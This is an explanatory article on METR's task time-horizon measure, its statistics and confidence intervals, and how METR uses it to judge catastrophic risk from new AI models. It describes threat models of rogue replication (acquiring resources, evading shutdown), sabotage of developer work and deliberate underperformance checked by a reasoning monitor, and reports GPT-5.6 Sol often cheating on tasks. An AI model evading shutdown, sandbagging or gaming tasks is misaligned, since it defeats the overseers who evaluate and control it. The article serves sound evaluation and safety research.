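# How METR used task time horizons to judge the risk of new AI models

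## What METR measures and what it is asked to judge

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models to find out whether they could cause a catastrophe. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR began using time horizons to judge whether a new model, or the models likely to follow it within months, could pose catastrophic risks.

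METR has published evaluations since March 2023, when it reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers provide the model access and usage that testing requires. It evaluates some models after release without the developer's help, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

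### Testing a model before its release

Most of the relevant reports come from pre-deployment evaluations, in which a developer briefly lets METR test a model before the public can use it. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 (a saved version earlier than the one released), according to OpenAI's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests. OpenAI also reported that METR's work on earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini spanned 15 days. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days. These periods leave little spare time, since a full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that collects METR's measurements.

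METR had an especially tight schedule for evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. It received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and another on November 7, which OpenAI declared final on November 11. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main results on runs made after the warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. The final report came out on November 19.

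METR publishes such reports on its own site, and the system card usually includes a summary. METR also has a separate web page of time horizons, where it posts a figure for a public model once it has an estimate it considers reliable. It does not judge risk there, and it warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

Developers have some power over what METR publishes about their models. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve both reports. In the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not interfere with conclusions about risk, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion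 that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". This power matters because METR used confidential information from OpenAI to settle a central figure in the Codex-Max report. Anthropic's terms were slightly different. METR drafted the summary on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

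### What the time horizon means

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because scores on AI benchmarks are hard to relate to the real world. A score of 60% has no obvious meaning outside the test, whereas an hour of a programmer's work does.

METR tests AI agents on a fixed set of tasks, called its task suite, drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the day-long tasks is to build an expert player for a new board game. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take; it uses estimates for the rest. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, read the results and continue. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to estimate how its chance of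 success varies with the time a task takes humans. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, though people often read it as how long GPT-5 works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

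A time horizon also doesn't measure how long someone can leave an agent unattended. An agent might work on a problem all night and fail, or spend days getting through a long list of small jobs. METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. It counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work without talking to one another. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

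The 50% in a time horizon describes an agent's record over a set of tasks, and its chance of success on any one of them may be far higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around its time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon is also much shorter when the required success rate is higher. GPT-5's 80% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 80%, was 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% time horizon.

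For its human baseline, METR times people who are competent but new to the task, and it suggests thinking of them as recent hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner.

### Two precursors of an AI takeover

METR's risk reports focus on AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and perhaps kill very large numbers of people. METR acknowledges widespread disagreement about how likely this is in the foreseeable future, but considers the risk serious enough to examine. In November 2025, it thought the abilities needed for a takeover were far off, so testing for them directly would have shown little. It looked instead for "precursors", which are abilities that would make a takeover much more plausible if a model had them. METR concentrates on two precursors.

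AI research automation means that AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as researchers without AI assistance, or otherwise set off very rapid progress. The concern is that such progress would cause or worsen harms, especially if someone stole the resulting systems or the developer handled them carelessly.

Rogue replication means that AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can evade shutdown. METR expects this to require robust performance in a hostile setting, since the systems would have to keep themselves running while hiding from police and companies' fraud-prevention teams.

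METR argues that if AI systems lack the abilities for both precursors, the risk of a takeover is probably low. The argument's weakness is that a takeover might not require either precursor, as METR concedes. The alternative route it discusses most is sabotage, in which an AI system that a developer uses for its own work quietly damages that work, making people less able to prevent a takeover later. METR assessed this danger for GPT-5 but left most of it out of the Codex-Max report, because it had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and because a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer. The "very low" takeover risk that METR reported for OpenAI's next six months is therefore based on the two precursors and largely leaves out sabotage. The assessment also excluded misuse by people, including help with biological or chemical weapons.

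Both precursors depend on what a system can do, so a measure of ability is relevant to them. A model that cannot replicate on its own, for example, poses no replication risk, whatever its aims. METR did not assess whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was aligned, meaning whether its aims matched those of the people in charge of it. In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved.

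### Why the judgment reaches past the model under test

A check just before release comes late for both AI research automation and rogue replication. Research automation would happen inside the developer, which has the researchers and computing power and can use a model for its own research well before selling access to it. A model capable of rogue replication could also escape during internal use. METR gives this as its reason for focusing on further development beyond the model it is evaluating. A clean result for that model would be weak evidence about the safety of a successor the developer is already using internally.

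OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 both warn that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model, and both suggest testing during development as one remedy. From GPT-5 onward, METR responded to this problem by forecasting.

METR had to define how much future development its judgment covered. For GPT-5, it considered "further incremental development", by which it meant improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5, with no significant change in the model's architecture or in the tools and access it had. METR later saw that this was close to circular, because it had declared a certain amount of improvement safe without establishing how soon developers would exceed it. In the Codex-Max report it switched to calendar time and asked what OpenAI might reach over the next six months, assuming no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or increase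 in computing power. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, the GPT-5 evaluation inspired METR to extend risk assessment across the industry, and it planned to assess each company as a whole instead of focusing on a single model.

### What the number did in each report

METR used the time horizon for little more than description when it evaluated GPT-4.5, but by GPT-5 it was basing much of a risk forecast on it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August calls the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward in judging new and near-future models. METR was more willing to rely on its measurements this time because OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model and an automated monitor checked GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

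| Report | Model | 50% time horizon | What METR used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | GPT-4.5 | about 30 minutes | To describe the model's ability, after quick experiments |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | about 1 hour 30 minutes | To compare the model with the past trend, which it exceeded; METR saw no sign of significant catastrophic risk |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | To help judge the model and further incremental development, which METR found unlikely to pose either danger |
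| November 19, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | As the starting point for a six-month projection, which METR compared with a level of danger |
| June 26, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours | Not relied on; METR turned to other benchmarks and the long-term trend |
| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | no headline figure | METR drew on five tasks to judge effects on AI research |

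The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI's summaries of METR's work. METR updated its tasks before measuring o3, so that result is not directly comparable with earlier ones. The wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol reflects how often the model cheated on its tasks and how METR chose to count those attempts.

For Opus 5.5, METR asked narrower and more immediate questions than before: whether the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as far from able to substitute for the company's research staff, and cites external testing as consistent with that finding. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

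### From a measurement to a verdict

The Codex-Max report explains how METR gets from a time horizon to a judgment about risk. METR describes the reasoning in three parts, but the first combines two different tasks, so it is easier to follow as four steps. All four support a conclusion of low risk, so underestimating the time horizon can invalidate the argument, while overestimating it does not.

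1. **Measure.** METR ran the model on 170 tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes.
2. **Bound.** It looked for ways in which that estimate could be far too low, such as an unsuitable scaffold, broken tasks or deliberate underperformance. Part of the reassurance came from statements by OpenAI that METR had not verified and assumed to be true.
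3. **Project.** It extended the past growth of the time horizon six months ahead on aggressive assumptions. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper bound. It could not rule out a break in the trend.
4. **Compare.** It set the 20 hours against the ability that it thought either precursor would require, and judged that models developed on trend would still fall short.

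## How task attempts become a time horizon

To measure a model, METR collects roughly a thousand passes and failures and fits a curve to them. The procedure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon.

### The tasks

METR's 2025 suite of 170 tasks draws on three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), contributes 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a tool for testing stock trades on past data runs 30 times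 faster.

RE-Bench contributes seven problems in machine-learning research, which METR rates at eight hours each. In one, the agent has to predict the best settings for a training run but can experiment only with runs less than a fiftieth as large.

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contributes 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to hold a password. METR wrote them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. They matter little for newer models. In a 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that leaving them out changes time horizons by less than 10%.

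METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

### Timing people

The professionals who do the HCAST tasks have about five years' experience on average and work in the same computer environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts across the whole suite, totaling 2,529 hours. They had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated those times from similar tasks and informal trial runs.

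SWAA tasks are so short that a few seconds of overhead could take longer than the task itself, so METR timed its own staff with a tool that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. On RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours to get the best result they could, instead of measuring how long they took. It used the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for agents. The human participants were allowed to use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been without them.

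When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts the task as two hours long, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and because it predicts the agents' success better. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimated in a note for METR (2026) that ordinary averages would make these combined times about 25% longer.

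METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation because people often failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool. The pay scheme also gave them a reason to abandon hard tasks early for ones where they expected to earn more. But some people must have failed because the task was hard, and ignoring them makes long tasks look shorter than they are. That lowers every model's time horizon, which could lead METR to underestimate a model's risk. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28–47%.

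Kwa and colleagues also applied the time-horizon method to the professionals who set the task times, and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task, but so many gave up early that the researchers consider the figure artificially low. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has overtaken these professionals.

### Scoring the agents

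An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so METR runs each agent several times on every task. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now describes six as its standard.

A program scores each attempt, and METR reduces the score to a pass or a failure. On HCAST tasks with partial scores, the pass mark is the target the human professionals were trying to reach. When Kwa and colleagues tried keeping the partial scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of nearly two hours. They think this overstates the ability of recent models, since it is easier to get half marks on average than to match a person half the time.

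METR groups similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, into families. An agent that can do one task in a family can probably do the others, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### The curve and its two parameters

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a task takes people, the agent's probability of success *p* is

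$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual passes and failures most probable. It then repeats the fit on resampled data to get a confidence interval.

The 50% time horizon is *h*. When a task's human time equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or 0.5. The slope *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a large *β* passes nearly every task below its time horizon and fails nearly every task above it, while an agent with a small *β* fails some short tasks and passes some very long ones.

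Because of the logarithm, only the ratio between two task lengths matters. Going from one hour to two reduces an agent's chances by the same amount, on this scale, as going from ten hours to twenty.

The formula adapts item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests. Test designers usually estimate question difficulty and student ability together, from the same answers. METR instead fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is therefore measured in hours and minutes and does not depend on which other agents METR has tested.

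The choice of a logistic curve is not based on a theory of how AI agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve a convenient form that does not describe how a model's reasoning gets worse as problems get harder.

### A worked example

METR published two time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 162 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve. The illustrative calculation below uses them to derive results that METR did not report.

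The logistic function reaches 0.8 when its input is about 1.39. The ratio of 162 to 30 is 5.4, or 2.43 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 2.43 gives a slope of about 0.57 per doubling of task length, so each doubling cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. The curve then gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes people | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
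| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 20 hours | 16% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon under three hours would still complete more than a quarter of eight-hour tasks and about one in six 20-hour tasks. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to the hardest task a model can do, which matters if a single success could cause harm.

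The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones because only 14 of the 170 tasks take people eight hours or more. The slope is also probably a little too shallow. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened every curve slightly. According to Barry's note for METR, removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

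### Two horizons from one curve

The 80% time horizon is calculated from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement of reliability. Kwa points out in a note for METR that if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and its 80% time horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

Failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Even a few such failures make a steep curve fit badly, so the fitted curve is shallow. This lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% time horizon.

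Barry tested the size of this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured by March 2026. He changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The effect was large because Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it had little data to constrain the far end of the curve. When Barry made the same change for other models, their 50% time horizons did not fall substantially.

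He also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% time horizon and about 2 in the 80% time horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% time horizon than METR's curve.

The method that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit was simpler than METR's and used a single slope for all models. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. If so, the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons may vary from model to model mostly because of noise.

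### Why METR uses task length

METR measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than by asking people to rate it or counting how many fail it. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, explained the choice in *47* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Ordinary benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything within a few years. METR wanted one scale to cover both GPT-2 and current models, and time can range from seconds to days.

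Rein also argued that the usual measures of difficulty mostly capture expertise. AI models looked very capable by that standard, since they could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, but they still struggled with practical chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, hoping to take expertise out of the measure and get closer to the number of steps a task requires.

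Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned whether the time a task takes people fully reflects how hard it is. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation if you know how, but the equation still seems harder in some sense. Rein acknowledged that many questions about the measure were still open and said METR had not tried every alternative.

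Length also leaves out some things that make tasks hard for AI agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as unclear feedback and mistakes the agent cannot undo. Agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict.

### Does difficulty rise evenly with task length?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person adds the same amount of difficulty, whether that time grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

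Kwa and colleagues found apparent support for this when they averaged the success rates of all their models on each task. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation. But they noticed a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. The pseudonymous writer shash42 objected in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the straight-line relationship looked good only for the SWAA tasks.

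The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption directly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's results for 26 AI models on all 228 tasks of the enlarged suite. For comparison, they used the version of METR's curve with one slope for every model, because it had predicted best in Barry's tests.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It could rise steeply in some places and stay flat in others, but it could never fall. METR had tried splines without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline to each AI model. They fitted one spline to all 26 models, which gave them far more data to determine its shape.

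They also built a second version based on item-response theory. It estimates a hidden difficulty for each task from how all the models performed on it, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. It also accounts for the dependence between repeated attempts at a task. If attempts were independent, all of an agent's runs on a task would have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases. In METR's data they did in 83%, so an agent's eighth attempt at a task adds much less information than its first.

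Nguyen and Fithian scored each version on task families they had left out of the fit. Both new versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though mainly because they were better at predicting models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range, which supports METR's assumption. But it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for an AI agent than one that takes 3 minutes.

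### What the flat stretch does to comparisons

On METR's charts, a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier, because an agent that can do most 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do most 30-minute ones. They found that models with time horizons of 4 and 15 minutes differed little in their chance of success at any task length.

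This mainly changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 period, some of which now fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are nearly the same. The 50% time horizons in METR's risk reports, from o3's hour and a half upward, are above the flat stretch, so it is reasonable to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by their 50% time horizons, allowing for the uncertainty in each figure.

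The 80% time horizons of these two models are 26 and about 30 minutes, at the upper edge of the flat stretch. If an agent succeeds about as often on 10-minute tasks as on 25-minute ones, it is hard to pinpoint the task length at which its success rate drops below 80%. A small difference in ability could then produce a large difference in the 80% time horizon, so these figures are weak evidence about whether one model is more reliable than another.

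METR's long-term trend also runs through the flat stretch, but the distortion is smaller than one might expect. The item-response version gives each model an ability score with no connection to hours or minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the two sets of figures were almost identical. The straight-line fit uses a model's results across the whole suite, so it tracked general ability well even where it got the times wrong. For a model from GPT-4's period, METR's figure is a better guide to how capable the model was than to the length of task it could complete half the time.

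How difficulty changes for tasks longer than any in the suite matters more for METR's forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch beyond that point, a small improvement in a model could take it from day-long tasks to much longer ones, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not predict the jump.

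## How wide the confidence intervals are and what they leave out

METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon runs from 75 to 350 minutes. It reflects how much the estimate could change with a different sample of tasks or different results from the model's attempts. It doesn't cover errors that would remain whichever tasks METR had chosen, such as mistakes in its figures for how long tasks take people.

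### The hierarchical bootstrap

To find out how much a time horizon depends on the choice of tasks, METR would ideally build many suites and run the model on each. That would be far too expensive, so it imitates new suites by drawing at random from the one it has. Statisticians call this a bootstrap. METR's version is hierarchical because it draws task families, then tasks, then attempts, as Barry's note for METR explains. The procedure for each model is as follows:

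1. METR draws task families at random until it has as many as the suite contains. It can draw the same family more than once, so some families come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, it draws from the model's attempts at that task.
4. It recalculates the family weights, fits the curve again and records the time horizon.
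5. It repeats all this many times and sets aside the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results span the 95% interval.

The redrawn suites differ a lot from the original. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 50 task families in METR's 2025 data, so a typical draw leaves out about 18 of them.

METR draws whole families of tasks because the tasks within a family are so similar. If it drew tasks individually, ten versions of the same puzzle would count as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

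The confidence interval shows how far the estimate would probably move if METR tested the model on another set of similar tasks. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his note for METR, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

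Repeating the runs on the same tasks usually changes the estimate much less. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it retested five models on its 2025 tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 270, although both confidence intervals ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more, from 122 minutes to 164, but that was also well within its interval.

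### The published intervals

The table below shows METR's estimates for four models. TH1 is METR's 2025 suite, and TH1.1 is the enlarged one. The last two columns show how far each end of the interval is from the estimate, as a ratio.

| Model | Suite | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
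| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 162 | 75 to 350 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 720 (12 hours) | about 320 to 3,960 (5.3 to 66 hours) | 2.3 | 5.5 |

METR's figures for the same model can differ slightly between publications. The risk report gave Codex-Max a time horizon of 162 minutes, while METR's January 2026 table gives 173 minutes on TH1, with an interval from 81 to 411. The 11-minute difference is trivial compared with the width of either interval.

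The intervals for the two OpenAI models extend by a factor of about two in each direction from the estimate. For the more capable Claude models, the lower end is also roughly a factor of two below the estimate, but the upper end can be several times the estimate.

### Why the upper end runs away

To find the point where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually passes. By February 2026, METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

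That left five long tasks that Opus 4.6 never solved. When a random draw misses most of them, little pulls the curve below 50%, and the crossing point can land far beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task METR had. The lower end is steadier because the model passes many shorter tasks, which keeps the crossing point from falling far.

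Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 12 hours and its 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of roughly 0.41 per doubling of task length. The simplified calculation in the table below holds that slope fixed and changes only the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks.

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 45% | 6 hours |
| 55% | 11 hours |
| 65% | 23 hours |
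| 75% | 51 hours |

Each increase of ten percentage points in the success rate roughly doubles the time horizon. If only 20 tasks are about as long as the horizon, ten points amount to two tasks. METR's actual fit uses the whole suite and lets the slope vary, but the estimate is still very sensitive to a few results.

Barry found a real example when he removed the 34 tasks whose text and solutions are public. For most models, this changed the 50% time horizon by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time.

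One possible explanation for the drop was that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench problems. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Adding long tasks narrows the confidence intervals for a while. TH1.1 has about twice as many long tasks as TH1, which brought the upper end for Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR announced the new suite in January 2026, but when it published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20, the upper end was again far above the estimate. In May, when METR added the still more capable Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model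 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Comparing models and judging danger

Every model attempts the same tasks, so much of the error is common to all of them. If METR's long tasks are easier than most work of that length, METR will overestimate the time horizons of all the strong models. The ratio between two models' time horizons will then be more accurate than either estimate by itself.

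Kwa says the error bars on comparisons are "a bit smaller" for this reason. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't tell from the published intervals how certain a comparison is. The intervals for GPT-5 and Codex-Max overlap almost completely, but this could happen even if Codex-Max came out ahead on nearly every draw of tasks. A proper test would draw the same tasks for both models each time and record the ratio of their time horizons. Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and Codex-Max's estimate was 17% above GPT-5's.

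Errors that affect all models equally can cancel out when models are compared with each other. They count in full when METR judges risk, because it compares a model's time horizon with a level of ability that it considers dangerous.

The upper end of the interval matters most here because METR is arguing that models fall short of the dangerous level. For Codex-Max, the upper end is 5 hours 50 minutes. With steady exponential growth, a forecast that starts from the upper end stays 2.2 times as high as one that starts from the estimate.

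The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to support the sort of judgment METR had made in November 2025. It ran from about 5 hours to more than 60 hours, while the upper bound METR had used in November was 20 hours.

A very high upper end mostly reflects missing data, though, and is weak evidence that the model is that capable. When METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5, it said it did not think the upper end of about 20 hours reflected the model's actual capability, based partly on its staff's experience using the model. The upper end later fell to about 12 hours when METR used the larger suite. METR's skepticism was reasonable, but it came from judgment and other evidence that the bootstrap does not include.

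### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in METR's results. The confidence interval includes this uncertainty, but METR accounts for it by resampling the tasks already in its suite, so the samples never include 100-hour tasks or kinds of work that the suite lacks.

METR also analyzes every redrawn suite in the same way, so a mistake in the analysis affects all the results, and the confidence interval doesn't account for it. For example, METR first published a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. The figure fell to about 12 hours on March 3, 2026, when METR corrected the mistaken penalty on steep slopes.

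METR also keeps its chosen curve shape the same in every refit. Barry's reasonable alternatives generally gave results inside METR's intervals, but mainly because the intervals are so wide.

Barry was least sure about the human times. METR uses the same time for a task in every redraw, as if it knew that time exactly. To measure the actual error, he looked at how much people's times varied on tasks that several of them had completed, and compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. He found that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four.

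Averaging several people's times reduces the error. By Barry's figures, the average of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable measured time and rely on an expert's estimate.

Measured times are especially rare among the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. METR has them for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rates at eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example of what can go wrong, in which METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

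### What noisy task times do to the estimate

Random errors in the human times can bias the time horizons. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks METR rates as longest are probably shorter than their ratings. If a model solves a task rated at 20 hours that really takes people 10, it gets too much credit. Barry therefore expects noise to inflate the 50% time horizons of the most capable models. But he expects it to lower 80% time horizons, because some tasks METR rates as short are really long, and models fail them.

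As a simple check, Barry treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' 50% time horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours. Most of the long time horizons therefore can't be explained by a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

He then used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It estimates the effect of noise by making the noise worse. Barry added random errors of various sizes to the human times, created 200 altered datasets for each size, and refitted the curve to all of them. On average, more noise gave Opus 4.6 a longer 50% time horizon. He described the relationship with the formula

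$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{b\lambda}$$

Here *h*(0) is the time horizon from the real data and *λ* is the amount of added noise, measured by its variance. A *λ* of 1 means Barry added as much noise as he thinks the data already contain. The constant *b*, which he estimated from the simulations, determines how quickly the time horizon rises with noise. Setting *λ* to −1 extrapolates to data with no noise.

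This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, according to Barry's note for METR. Barry also applied it to the version of the curve that has one slope for all models, where it lowered the estimate only slightly, from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement between the two curves may therefore have come from their different sensitivity to noise.

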